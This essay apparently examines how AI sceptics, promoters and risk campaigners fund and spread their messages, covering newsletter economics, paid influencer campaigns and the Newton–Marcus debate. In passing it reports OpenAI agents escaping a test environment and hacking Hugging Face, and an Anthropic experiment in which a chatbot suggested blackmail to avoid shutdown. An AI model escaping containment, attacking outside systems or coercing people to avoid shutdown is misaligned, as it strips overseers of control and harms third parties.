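Zitron also gives readers particular people to blame. In the piece that the Financial Times described, he called Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, "either a liar or a specific kind of idiot". He blames the decline of Google's search engine largely on one executive, Prabhakar Raghavan. Luu, who used to work at Google, thinks this is mistaken. In 2013 a search engineer there told Luu that advertisements would gradually look more like ordinary results, because each small change made a lot of money. This happened, and Luu argues that it would have happened whoever was in charge.

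The version with a villain spreads better, perhaps because it is easier to be angry at a person than at an incentive. Naming people can also have a practical purpose. Zitron told Hickey that public pressure works, citing the Wall Street Journal columnist Joanna Stern, whose article on faulty MacBook keyboards he credits with helping to make Apple replace them.

Followers then repeat the message. *Better Offline* has its own Reddit forum, r/BetterOffline, where Zitron often joins in. On other sites, Luu read many discussions of Zitron's work and kept finding the same defence, that critics attack his style because they can't answer his points. This defence often appeared below comments that had tried to answer those points. Reddit users also said they had been banned from Zitron's forum for posting evidence that AI had improved, but Luu didn't verify their complaints.

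### What the financial reporting is worth

The best argument for Zitron is that he read the companies' accounts. Bateman and Zitron (2025) debated the AI boom in *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute. The introduction described Zitron as among the first to call AI a bubble and his work on AI finances as essential even for his critics. In early 2024, when much coverage was about what AI might soon do, he was quoting earnings calls in which companies said that AI had added nothing to their revenue. The Argument considers his work much worse since then, but accepts that his case was reasonable at the time.

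Some of the later work is useful too. In August 2026 Zitron used Microsoft's disclosures to estimate that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in its 2026 financial year. The estimate is relevant to judging demand for AI because it suggests that most of Microsoft's AI revenue came from one customer that was losing money.

He also objects to "annualised revenue", the figure AI companies like to announce. He told Newcomer that Anthropic reportedly calculates it by adding 12 times its monthly subscription income to 13 times the last four weeks' income from customers who pay by use. Subscriptions tend to continue from month to month, but pay-by-use income can jump around. Zitron mentioned a report that one customer had spent $500 million on Anthropic's models in April. If all of that fell within the four weeks, it would add

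13 × $500 million = $6.5 billion

to annualised revenue, even if the customer never spent another dollar. Newcomer replied that a company which exaggerates this month will look bad next month, and that the reported revenue had kept rising. Zitron's point shows that the figure can mislead. It doesn't show that Anthropic's revenue was much lower than people thought.

Like Zitron, reporters were examining the finances of AI companies. His account of Anthropic's formula came from the technology publication The Information. Newcomer had published a case against OpenAI's valuation when it stood at $157 billion, and Heer notes that financial experts and other journalists have raised many concerns about the spending.

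The Argument points to a more careful analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated OpenAI's costs and revenue over the whole life of GPT-5. Epoch found that OpenAI made money running the model, but not enough to recover its development cost before a newer model replaced it. That finding would strengthen a sceptic's case about AI profits, but The Argument says Zitron can't use it because he has come to believe that the companies are lying about the underlying numbers. His reporting on what filings contain is probably more useful to readers than his claims about what they prove.

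### The paying core

Zitron doesn't publish the number of people who pay for his newsletter. For illustration, suppose it has 80,000 subscribers and 3% of them pay $70 a year. That is 2,400 people and

80,000 × 0.03 × $70 = $168,000

a year, before fees and costs. The other 77,600 subscribers bring in nothing directly, though some may pay later or forward the emails to people who will. The same sum with other invented numbers shows how little the size of the list matters compared with the commitment of the people on it:

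| Newsletter | Subscribers | Share who pay | Paying readers | Yearly income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 80,000 | 3% | 2,400 | $168,000 |
| Twice as broad, less committed | 160,000 | 1% | 1,600 | $112,000 |
| Half as broad, more committed | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 | $280,000 |

A newsletter writer does better by delighting a few thousand people than by mildly interesting a hundred thousand. Losing paying readers is also much more dangerous than losing free ones. The technology writer Taylor Lorenz has 97,000 subscribers but lost a third of the paying ones within several months, according to an Ankler article quoted in *It's getting harder to sell a newsletter* (Newman, 2026). If the newsletter in the example lost a third of its paying readers, its list would shrink by only 1%, but its income would fall by $56,000. Newman, who sells a newsletter of technology advice, has also found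 it harder to attract new paying readers in 2026, and blames the economy and people's tiredness with email and subscriptions.

Zitron depends on this less than many newsletter writers do. He also has the public relations firm, the podcast and a book contract with Penguin Random House, and says he doesn't need advertising to support the newsletter. The podcast does put pressure on him to attract as many listeners as possible, because its broadcaster sells advertising. At the end of *Thank You* he begged readers, half joking, to download every episode and make their families do the same.

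### Audience capture

If a few thousand people pay a writer to say that AI is a bubble, the writer could lose income by changing position. Luu quotes Michał Zalewski, a computer security expert who blogs as lcamtuf, on where this can lead. Zalewski writes that the surest way to become popular is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt", because nobody gets on television by saying that AI has some merit and some hype. He says a provocative stance brings more attention and the writer becomes more provocative in response, until the opinion can no longer change because it has become "an identity, a personal brand". Zalewski gives Zitron's newsletter as an example.

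Part of this description would be true even if no writer ever changed, because audiences may pick out the people who were already the most certain. The famous sceptics would then be extreme, and the moderate ones would stay obscure. Luu admires the reasoning of another critic of AI, who writes as whitequark and has a much smaller following. Audience capture is the stronger claim that followers' rewards change what a given writer says.

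No published study appears to have tested this on AI commentators of any camp. For Zitron, the best evidence is his own account, which shows that his audience rewarded anger and that he noticed. In *Thank You* he wrote that whenever he worried he had "gone too hard", an outpouring of support surprised him. The post in which he had gone hardest became his favourite.

His arguments have also changed since then. The Argument compared his articles from 2024 and 2025 with those from 2026. In the earlier ones he said that companies weren't using AI and that it added little value, while in the later ones he put much more weight on fraud. By then far more companies were using AI, but his conclusion was the same. One might expect a writer following the evidence to soften the conclusion, or at least to explain the change of argument.

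However, the dates make it hard to argue that Zitron's audience simply radicalised him. In early 2024, before the podcast began, he told Hickey that his view was neither "everything sucks" nor "breathless hype", but in the same conversation he was already scathing about Google, Meta and Elon Musk. In March 2024 he asked in an article whether AI had peaked, and most of his current subscribers signed up after that. They can't have given him the idea of an AI bubble, though they may have made it harder to drop.

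He has also made concessions that his followers may not have liked. He told Newcomer that he "definitely flubbed" the timing of the boom's end, and that he had never denied that language models can write some code. Someone who sincerely believed in 2024 that the industry was wasting money would also have good reason to be angrier in 2026, when it was spending far more.

Researchers could test for audience capture by scoring a writer's posts for certainty and anger, then checking whether the writer publishes more posts with similar scores after one brings in many paying readers. They could also compare posts from before and after the launch of a paid tier. They would need to include promoters of AI as well, because an optimist with a loyal following has the same reasons not to disappoint it.

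### Friends of the blog

Zitron belongs to a group of writers who recommend one another. White, in *Friends of the blog*, describes her newsletter as part of "a loose collective of independent publications" and lists six others, including those of Zitron, Brian Merchant, Paris Marx and Edward Ongweso Jr. Gary Marcus, Emily Bender and Alex Hanna aren't on the list, but they compete for some of the same readers. Each offers something different:

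| Writer | Main outlets | What the audience gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ed Zitron | *Where's Your Ed At*, *Better Offline* | AI companies' finances, with a lot of anger at their bosses |
| Brian Merchant | *Blood in the Machine*, *System Crash* | Work and power, with the Luddites as the historical model |
| Paris Marx | *Disconnect*, *Tech Won't Save Us*, *System Crash* | Criticism of technology billionaires and the futures they promise |
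| Gary Marcus | *Marcus on AI* | A scientist's case that the current approach to AI will fail |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* | Mocking, line-by-line criticism of claims about AI |

Merchant and Marx co-host *System Crash*. Marx invited Zitron onto *Tech Won't Save Us* in March 2024, citing the launch of *Better Offline*, in an episode carried by The Nation (2024). Merchant appeared on *Better Offline* with the writer Cory Doctorow, and White recommended the episode in *Activity tagged "tech industry"*, a collection of links on her website. Zitron recruited Ongweso and David Roth, of the sports site Defector, for a week of shows from a technology fair in January 2025, and later appeared on Defector's podcast in *A Feast Of Sludge, With Ed Zitron*.

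This kind of promotion is free and reaches people who already like criticism of the technology industry, some of whom already pay for it. The writers may also be competing for the same money, since five newsletters at Zitron's price would cost a reader $350 a year.

Their arguments are not always compatible. Marcus wants researchers to build better AI, while Bender and Hanna reject the term "AI". Zitron's case rests largely on AI's failure to make money, so sustained, large, audited profits would badly damage it. They would damage Merchant's much less, because he draws on the Luddites, who objected to what machines did to workers, and profitable machines can still harm workers. Zitron also calls himself a technology enthusiast and bought Apple's Vision Pro headset with his own money, which contrasts slightly with the title of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*.

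Followers may not notice these differences. Someone who hears about AI finances from Zitron and about labour from Merchant, and knows that they are friendly, could easily come to believe that AI is both a financial disaster and a threat to workers. Cross-promotion could therefore lead readers to adopt a full set of sceptical beliefs, even if each writer argued for only some of them.

In a single sentence of *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble*, Zitron objects to financial waste, environmental destruction and a "sickly" industry in which nearly everyone loses money. His interview with Newcomer suggests one reason for combining these objections. Newcomer asked why it mattered if some deluded rich people were wasting their own money. Zitron pointed to data centres spreading across the country, gas turbines polluting Black neighbourhoods, stolen work and threats to people's jobs. Most newsletter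 readers aren't deciding whether to buy shares in an AI company, so a writer who wants them to care about its losses has to explain how those losses could hurt them.

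## How promoters and risk campaigners reach audiences, and who pays

Readers partly fund sceptical newsletters. Most of what promoters and risk campaigners publish is free to read or watch, because AI companies, advertisers, political donors or charities pay for it.

### Essays and daily newsletters

Company leaders can reach the public by posting essays online, as Dario Amodei did with "Machines of Loving Grace". An essay like this earns nothing itself, but the author's company sells AI and raises money from investors, so a reader who comes to expect great things of AI is a possible customer or shareholder. Forlini's *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a less optimistic essay in September 2026, about his concerns for humanity.

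Daily AI newsletters make money from advertising. Rowan Cheung started the best-known one, The Rundown AI, in 2023 after a series of viral tweets. It now has around two dozen employees and takes in at least $10 million a year, as Perez-Gonzalez reported in *He bootstrapped his newsletter to eight-figure revenue* (2026).

The Rundown AI tells advertisers that its main newsletter has 2.1 million subscribers, about 20 times as many as Ed Zitron's. It calls them all "daily active readers", which can't be right, because it also says that 54.8% open a typical issue, which would be about 1.15 million people. It promises advertisers between 900,000 and a million impressions (appearances of the ad in an opened email).

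Each weekday issue has two main ad slots. Sponsors send a few bullet points, and the newsletter's editors turn them into copy that fits its style. On some Sundays a company can buy the entire issue, and past sponsored issues have promoted products from Microsoft, Meta, Google and Cisco. A whole issue brings the sponsor 25,000 to 50,000 clicks, compared with 2,000 to 4,000 for an ordinary main ad.

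The prices aren't on the page, but The Newsletter Growth Memo, a letter for people in the newsletter business, assumes that advertisers pay about $30 per thousand impressions. At that rate an ad with 900,000 impressions costs $27,000, and two ads in each of 260 issues a year would bring in

260 × 2 × $27,000 ≈ $14 million

if every space sold at full price. This is roughly consistent with what Perez-Gonzalez reported. Advertising isn't the only income, though. When the newsletter had 1.4 million readers, the Memo put its revenue at about $10 million a year and reported that Cheung had said nearly half the business came from an online school, which costs $1,000 a year.

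The Rundown has a strong reason to be positive about AI. Its sponsors want readers who will try AI products, and 87% of its readers say they want to use AI tools in their work. If the newsletter told them that most of these tools aren't worth having, it would annoy its sponsors and make its courses harder to sell. Repeat sponsors fill over 80% of its advertising calendar, so upsetting a few could be expensive. Cheung also gets interviews with people such as Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, which a harsher journalist might find harder to arrange. None of this shows that the newsletter has suppressed bad news, since someone who already loved AI would write much the same newsletter and attract the same advertisers.

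Promoters use fear too. *The Rise of the Anti-AI Movement*, a February 2026 episode of the daily show The AI Daily Brief, sorts AI's critics into nine groups and is fairly generous to most of them. It grants, for example, that someone can coherently think AI is changing everything and still consider AI companies overpriced. It is much harder on capability sceptics, because people who believe them "will be extremely far behind". That may be true, but the fear of falling behind is also used to sell a $1,000 course.

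### Warnings that went viral

The same month, Matt Shumer's essay about being left behind, *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), reached far more people than any newsletter. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the HyperWrite AI tools. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people had barely noticed Covid-19 and were weeks away from lockdown. He wrote that AI had begun to replace human work and told readers to get their finances in order. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* reported 33 million views on X, and Il Sole 24 Ore's *The debate* later reported more than 60 million.

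Mediaite quotes the magazine editor Jeffrey Bilbro, who dismissed the essay as the work of "someone with a vested interest in spreading AI hype". The interest is real, since a reader who panics about falling behind may well buy an AI tool. But people without a product to sell were saying similar things about the pace of progress. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in their own *Something big is happening in AI*, agreed that AI can complete complex tasks at record speed, but they thought the essay was right about nothing else and called its tone irresponsible.

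On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in a post that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Within two days it had more than 150 million views. Anthropic's head of alignment (the work of making AI do what people intend) shared the post and put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10%.

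Forlini, who covers AI for Fortune, suggests that the public was ready to listen because OpenAI's agents had recently escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face. But she found the post frustratingly vague. It had no emails, no examples of managers ignoring a danger and no proposed law, so she expected it to create more anxiety than change. A researcher can be right about a company without having documents to show, but readers then have less reason to believe the claim.

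The view counts for both posts overstate how many people read them. X counts a view whenever a logged-in user sees a post, even if the same person has seen it before or scrolls straight past. Far fewer than 150 million people will have read Coxon's argument.

Books and videos hold people's attention for longer. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* earns money from sales, but Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote it, work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that relies on donations. The trailer for *The AI Doc*, a documentary on the same threat, has had 5.8 million views on YouTube, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*.

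The article also describes how Drew Spartz, who runs the YouTube channel Species, found a larger audience. Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video reached 10 million views. More recently he has moved from industry news to stories about how AI might take over the world, because they evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

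This is close to audience capture, because viewers rewarded a more frightening presentation and the channel became more frightening. It isn't a full case, since Spartz may have been just as worried about AI before the change. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher whose company DeepLearning.AI teaches people to use the technology, describes the full pattern in *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He recalls people who began with mild warnings, received attention and praise, and became more alarmist over time. He adds that people feel they must stay consistent with what they have already said. He names nobody, so readers can't check whether those people were responding to praise or to better AI systems.

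### Do warnings advertise the product?

In 2021 Lee Vinsel, who studies the history of technology, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's exaggerated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. In *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*, Belshaw connects the term with an example from the writer Cory Doctorow. Meta wants investors to believe that its technology is amazingly good at making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta has built a mind-control ray is repeating that sales pitch. Saying that the advertising doesn't work very well would hurt Meta more.

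The National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises a related complaint that Vinsel made later. He argued that academics who say they care about technology's harms tend to study whatever technology is newest and most hyped. Much of it is hardly in use yet, so it can't be what is hurting people now.

Vinsel was criticising critics, who might help a company without meaning to. Others have accused the industry of spreading fear on purpose. An early example is New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin*, which appeared in 2023 after Elon Musk and others signed an open letter calling for a halt in AI development. It pointed out that talk of an apocalypse kept Musk in the news and made him look like a visionary, but conceded that he might also believe it. In his letter, Ng mentions entrepreneurs who use the supposed dangers to excite investors,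 reasoning that technology able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". After Coxon's post, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) argued that stories about rogue AI bring the industry press coverage and impress investors, but that the greater threat is environmental.

Paris Marx wants people to trust the industry less and Ng wants the industry to build faster, but the charge suits both because it lets them dismiss the risk of extinction without arguing about what future systems could do.

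Many risk warners can reply that they are asking for the product to be stopped. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. If governments agreed, the AI companies would lose what most excites their investors. Yudkowsky and Soares also want nobody to build superintelligence, and Coxon accused two companies by name. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that helping AI labs is not why safety advocates are raising the alarm.

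Kokotajlo also said that many people in the movement risk being "too cozy with AI companies", and the movement's financial ties give some grounds for this concern. Former employees of AI companies often keep shares in them, and two of the movement's most influential donors, the Facebook cofounder Dustin Moskovitz and the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Anthropic presents itself as more careful than its competitors, so fear of those competitors could help its business. But a donor who wanted only to make Anthropic richer would be unlikely to fund people who demand a ban on its most ambitious work.

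The charge that warnings about AI are advertising is more plausible for executives, who also sell AI. Anyone making it still has to explain why executives would choose advertising that frightens the public. One possible explanation is that investors and voters react differently to the warnings, and a company may accept some hostility from voters in return for a higher valuation. The executives may also mean what they say. Both could be true of the same person, and outsiders can't easily distinguish the two motives. Ng acknowledges that anyone's real motives are hard to guess and writes that he prefers to argue about policies.

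A warning can be correct even if it is also good advertising. Whether superintelligence would be dangerous depends on how such systems would behave, not on who benefits from saying so. Although extinction is still a forecast, Vinsel's complaint about studying products that nobody uses applies somewhat less to AI now that half of American adults use chatbots and a real company, Hugging Face, has been attacked.

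### Build American AI

Some groups pay other people to spread their message. The richest on the promoters' side is Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs advertisements about issues and isn't legally required to name its donors. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is a kind of American political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Build American AI launched with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising and to argue for national AI rules in place of state ones, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*.

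By August 2026 Build American AI had about $50 million and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin (Curi, *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states*, 2026). *The propaganda campaign to convince you to love data centers* (Ecarma, 2026) names backers of the wider network, including OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir cofounder Joe Lonsdale, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Build American AI keeps its donors private, so it isn't clear how much any of them gave to the group and how much to the super PAC.

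It varies its advertisements with the audience. In some it shows flags and insists that America must lead the AI race. In others it attacks Wall Street elitism and promises "a more inclusive economy", next to stock photographs of young Black professionals. In posts about data centres it emphasises jobs, but Ecarma replies that even a large site usually needs fewer than 200 permanent workers.

The group also hired social media creators through a marketing agency, SM4. The agency offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video, according to WIRED. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, quotes WIRED's article at length in *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), and other accounts, such as IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, rest on the same article. But WIRED's evidence is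 fairly direct, because SM4 had invited the reporter, Taylor Lorenz, to take part, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers.

In one of the sample lines Build American AI supplied, the creator has "just learned" that China is trying hard to beat the United States in AI, and worries that China could get personal data "from me and my kids" and take American jobs. People who fear that AI companies will take their data and jobs can direct those fears at China instead.

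According to a briefing document, the campaign had concentrated on left-leaning women who post about family and lifestyle, and would now add left-leaning political commentators, business and technology leaders, and men who post about lifestyle. One mother told her 412,000 Instagram followers that it was important to invest in American AI. She and another creator labelled their posts as advertisements but didn't name the funder, a group with ties to the AI industry. The Tech Oversight Project calls such posts undisclosed, which is true of the funder but not of the payment.

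A second network is harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 people on X who had "likely" taken money to share mostly pro-industry articles. Few of the posts carried any label. Model Republic, which belongs to The Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of the AI companies, identified the posts by following their shortened links. These passed through a tracking address that a marketing firm called Urban Legend seems to use. Under its old terms, the firm paid creators for results such as clicks and sign-ups. Together, the links and terms are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but weaker evidence that each person was paid for each post. The firm declined to comment.

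The clients are mostly unknown. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI, a group with links to OpenAI's president. But that group is unlikely to have paid for the many articles that attacked OpenAI and Anthropic for being "woke".

The federal government has joined in. *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes officials posting jokes and images that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources, and many of its members take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

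### How the risk campaigners use creators

For about a decade, wealthy donors to AI safety spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, governments and other elite institutions to take the risk of extinction seriously. Some campaigners have recently turned to the general public and found that few people watch a campaign group's own videos.

ControlAI, which is based in Britain, has reached far more people by paying other YouTube creators than through its own channel. All the videos on its channel in 2025 and early 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total. One video that it paid another creator to make received 1.6 million, and an episode it sponsored of the popular science show SciShow received 1.8 million. One of the collaborations was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

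The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter, gives grants to creators. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month. Applicants propose their own videos, newsletters or podcasts, and the institute prefers people who already have a following and will keep returning to the subject. Since September, its *Digital Media Accelerator* page has listed its priorities as the industry's "race-to-replace", growing harms from advanced AI, and possible loss of control over it. Creators must disclose the institute's support "in a manner appropriate for their platform".

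The Frame Fellowship, a training scheme, brought about a dozen experienced creators together in Berkeley for eight weeks. Sixty per cent of their posts in that time had to be about AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly discusses AI and work on TikTok, where about 70% of her followers are women. Build American AI was looking for a similar audience of people who follow someone they like and don't usually hear about AI policy.

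| | Build American AI | ControlAI | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funder | Nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors | Nonprofit | Nonprofit |
| Payment | $5,000 offered for a TikTok video | Not reported | About $100,000 a month for all projects |
| Script | Sample lines | Not reported | Creators propose their own content |
| Target audience | Followers of left-leaning family and lifestyle creators, later also of political and business ones | Viewers of popular science and AI channels | Existing followers of many kinds of creator, especially people new to the subject |
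| Disclosure | Two creators said "advertisement" but didn't name the sponsor | Not reported | Creators must disclose the support |

The Future of Life Institute's disclosure rule is better than what WIRED found at Build American AI, but this compares a written policy with what two people did. A fair comparison would require checking whether the institute's creators follow the rule and what SM4's contracts say.

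A funder that lets creators write their own material can still shape the message by choosing people who already want to warn about AI. ControlAI's choice of SciShow is a partial exception, because SciShow's best-known presenter, Hank Green, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". On his personal channel, he has interviewed both a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and critics of AI hype.

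The promoters have much more money. At $100,000 a month, the institute's programme would take more than 40 years to spend the $50 million that Build American AI had in August. This compares one programme with a whole organisation, and much of the $50 million will go on ordinary advertising and local organising. Both sides also have allies with their own budgets.

### Choosing the message by testing it

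Ng objects to how some campaigners decide what to say. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he describes a British group's large study of messages meant to raise alarm about AI. Warnings of human extinction mostly failed. Messages about warfare and the environment worked better, and those about job losses and harm to children made people want to act. Ng says he respects anyone who sincerely fears extinction, though he strongly disagrees. He worries about organisations that look for whichever message turns people against AI and then spread it, because this could lead to bad laws. He compares this to the fear of nuclear power, which he blames for millions of deaths from air pollution from other energy sources.

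Ng also has a stake in this debate. His company teaches AI skills, and in the same letter he supports a White House plan to override state laws that limit AI development, which is also Build American AI's main cause.

He doesn't name the British group, and no campaign group appears to have answered the letter directly. Campaigners' statements elsewhere partly support him. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, also found that the public ranks extinction last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Some videos funded by safety groups leave out the direst forecasts. The Future of Life Institute, which wants to prevent the loss of control over AI, lists the replacement of workers first among its topics.

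Other campaigners do the reverse. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who founded the research group Palisade, told the creators in Berkeley that he starts conversations in bars and airports by saying, "I think we might all die." He no longer uses the technical vocabulary, but his message is still the one that did worst in the study.

The best answer to Ng is that campaigners can choose which concerns to emphasise without being dishonest, as long as they believe what they say. A doctor who wants a teenager to stop smoking may talk about bad breath before cancer, and smoking causes both. Someone who fears superintelligence can also sincerely care about jobs, and the Clearer Thinking survey suggests that people who worry about one tend to worry about the other. A group misleads people when it campaigns on a concern it considers minor or doubtful, or when it recruits them with one cause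 and then counts them as supporters of another, such as by assuming that a parent who signed a petition about chatbots and children also wants a ban on superintelligence.

Ng's test is whether a group's position is consistent or just whatever it thinks will sway the public at the moment. By that standard, Build American AI's advertisements deserve the same suspicion. The group promotes national pride to one audience, economic inclusion to another, and a message about children's data to mothers, though it too may believe all of these things.

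### Whether paid content changes minds

Nearly all the figures that these campaigns and the press report are views, clicks and followers. They show that a message was shown to people, and sometimes that people were curious enough to click. Spartz's video gained millions of views from one word in its title, but those views don't show whether it changed anyone's opinion.

A video's view count alone doesn't show whether the sponsor's money was well spent. If a $5,000 video reaches 100,000 people and persuades one in a thousand, the sponsor has changed 100 minds at $50 each. If it persuades only one in 100,000, the sponsor has paid $5,000 to change one mind.

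National polls don't show a clear effect from either side. Concern about AI has been flat in Pew's surveys since 2023, although both Build American AI and the Future of Life Institute's programme began after that. Gallup has more recently found a rise in negative views, the opposite of what Build American AI's donors were paying for. But opinion might have worsened further without its campaign, and the two sides' efforts could have partly cancelled each other out. A campaign that reaches a few million people could also change many of their minds without noticeably moving a national poll.

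Experiments can measure a change of opinion directly, though people are more attentive when reading a message in a survey than when scrolling through TikTok. A more realistic test would show a sponsored video to a random half of a creator's followers and ask both halves about AI a month later. Researchers could also tell some of the viewers who sponsored it. If "an AI industry group paid for this" makes the video much less persuasive, the sponsor benefits considerably from a label that reads only "advertisement".

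Some of these campaigns may not need to persuade many people, because a few thousand supporters willing to contact a politician could be more useful to them than a million people who watch a video and forget it. Build American AI's advertisements ask supporters to sign a letter to Congress, and ControlAI's website has a prominent "take action" button.

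## How the camps answer and provoke each other

Commentators without a sponsor can still find readers by starting a public dispute. One of the best-documented disputes began on 5 December 2024, when the technology journalist Casey Newton criticised AI sceptics in Platformer's *The phony comforts of AI skepticism*. Within about a week, at least five other writers had replied and Newton had published a response.

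### Newton's two camps

Newton had just been to a conference in Berkeley where AI engineers, safety researchers and former officials discussed the technology's dangers. He came away thinking that AI's critics were split between outsiders, who post on social networks and write newsletters, and insiders, who build or study the systems. The outsiders held that AI "is fake and sucks", but Newton agreed with the insiders that it was "real and dangerous".

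Newton used "real" to mean a genuine innovation that would probably sustain a large and profitable industry, which treats whether AI works and whether it makes money as one question. He noted that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users and that technology companies planned to spend a quarter of a trillion dollars on AI infrastructure the following year. He also listed things AI had done in 2024, such as detecting tuberculosis from the sound of a patient's voice. The list is evidence that AI works for at least some purposes, but the planned spending shows only that companies expected it to be profitable. Newton conceded that investors occasionally misjudge a whole sector.

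As he understood it, the sceptics' case was that language models predict text without understanding it, so they can't become superintelligent. The sceptics also argued that making the models larger brings ever smaller improvements, and that the companies may never get past this and so will probably never recover their investment. Newton associated this view with Gary Marcus, who had published questions that GPT-2 and GPT-3 got wrong. GPT-4 got them all right. Marcus told Newton by email that newer models had learned the published questions and would often miss slight variations. New questions of the same kind would be a fair test of his claim.

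Newton worried that people who expect a bubble to burst won't prepare for the damage capable systems can do. He quoted Amazon's chief security officer, who said attempted attacks had risen from about 100 million a day to 750 million in six or seven months. The figure doesn't separate attacks that used AI from those that didn't.

The weakest part of the essay was its distinction between outsiders and insiders. Marcus pointed out that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had said that language models "suck". Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the people most convinced that AI is dangerous, works for a nonprofit, not an AI company.

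### What the replies changed

Marcus replied the next day in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton’s distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, and began by agreeing with Newton on several points. He wanted a dedicated regulator. He also thought society should start preparing for more dangerous AI even if there was only a 5% chance that he was wrong about diminishing returns, partly because a global treaty would take about a decade. But he denied holding the view Newton associated with him. He expected AGI to arrive eventually, through new ideas rather than bigger language models, with language models remaining one tool among many.

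Marcus's main objection was that Newton had offered a false choice, because a stupid system can be dangerous too. Propagandists don't need accurate software, and an army could choose targets with a system that makes things up. Marcus then addressed capability, profit and harm separately. He doubted that bigger language models would lead to AGI, doubted the companies' business model, and thought the existing tools were dangerous because they were powerful and unreliable.

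In *Weighing in on Casey Newton's "AI is fake and sucks" debate*, David Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, wrote that it was unfair to judge a whole camp by its most glib remarks. He admitted that he had probably posted some version of "AI is fake and it sucks" himself while laughing at a headline, but his considered view was that generative AI is dangerous because it doesn't work as advertised. He compared it to ShotSpotter, a system that uses microphones to locate gunfire. In 2012 the New York Times reported privacy worries, which assume that the system works. In 2024, after police departments had spent millions on the system, the newspaper reported an audit that found it wasted New York police officers' time.

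Karpf also conceded one of Newton's main points, that sceptics hadn't admitted how much the models had improved, but replied that promoters had been wrong too. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton expected AI to replace radiologists within five years. Karpf proposed judging wrong forecasts more harshly when the forecaster has more power. This is a reasonable way to decide whom journalists should watch most closely, but it doesn't help in deciding whose forecasts to believe.

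Other replies conceded less. Ongweso (2024), in *The phony comforts of useful idiots*, called the essay lazy and intellectually dishonest, and complained that asking whether AI was "real" did not explain why people use it or why employers introduce it. In Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences*, Paris Marx recalled that Newton had once tried to keep an open mind about cryptocurrency and later said he deeply regretted it. Marx considers AGI a science-fiction dream, and so also disagreed with Marcus, who expects it to happen.

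Newton responded to his critics in Platformer's *What I learned from the “AI is fake and sucks” debate*. According to Karpf, Newton still thought his description was fair. Marcus then stated his own claim more narrowly in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*. He wrote that the models had improved quickly between 2020 and 2022 and were now improving more slowly, but that no sceptic had said they had stopped improving.

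| Question | Newton's essay | The replies | Where it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has AI improved? | Yes, and sceptics ignore it | Marcus and Karpf agree that it has | A narrower dispute about whether progress has slowed |
| Can unreliable AI be dangerous? | Hardly discussed | Marcus and Karpf say yes | Newton pointed to his reporting on deepfakes but kept his two camps |
| Will there be superintelligence? | Nobody knows | Marcus expects AGI, but not soon; Marx calls superintelligence a myth | The sceptics disagreed with one another |
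| Who are the sceptics? | Mostly Marcus | Marcus names 15 others | Newton stood by his description |

The exchange usefully moved the dispute over capability from whether AI is fake, which evidence can hardly settle, to the testable question of whether it is improving as fast as before. According to The Argument, AI improved much faster over the next two years than it had between 2022 and 2024. Readers could easily have missed this shift in the dispute, though, because it came with insults. Marcus called Newton a fan boy and wrote that Newton would invite the critics onto his podcast if he "had balls".

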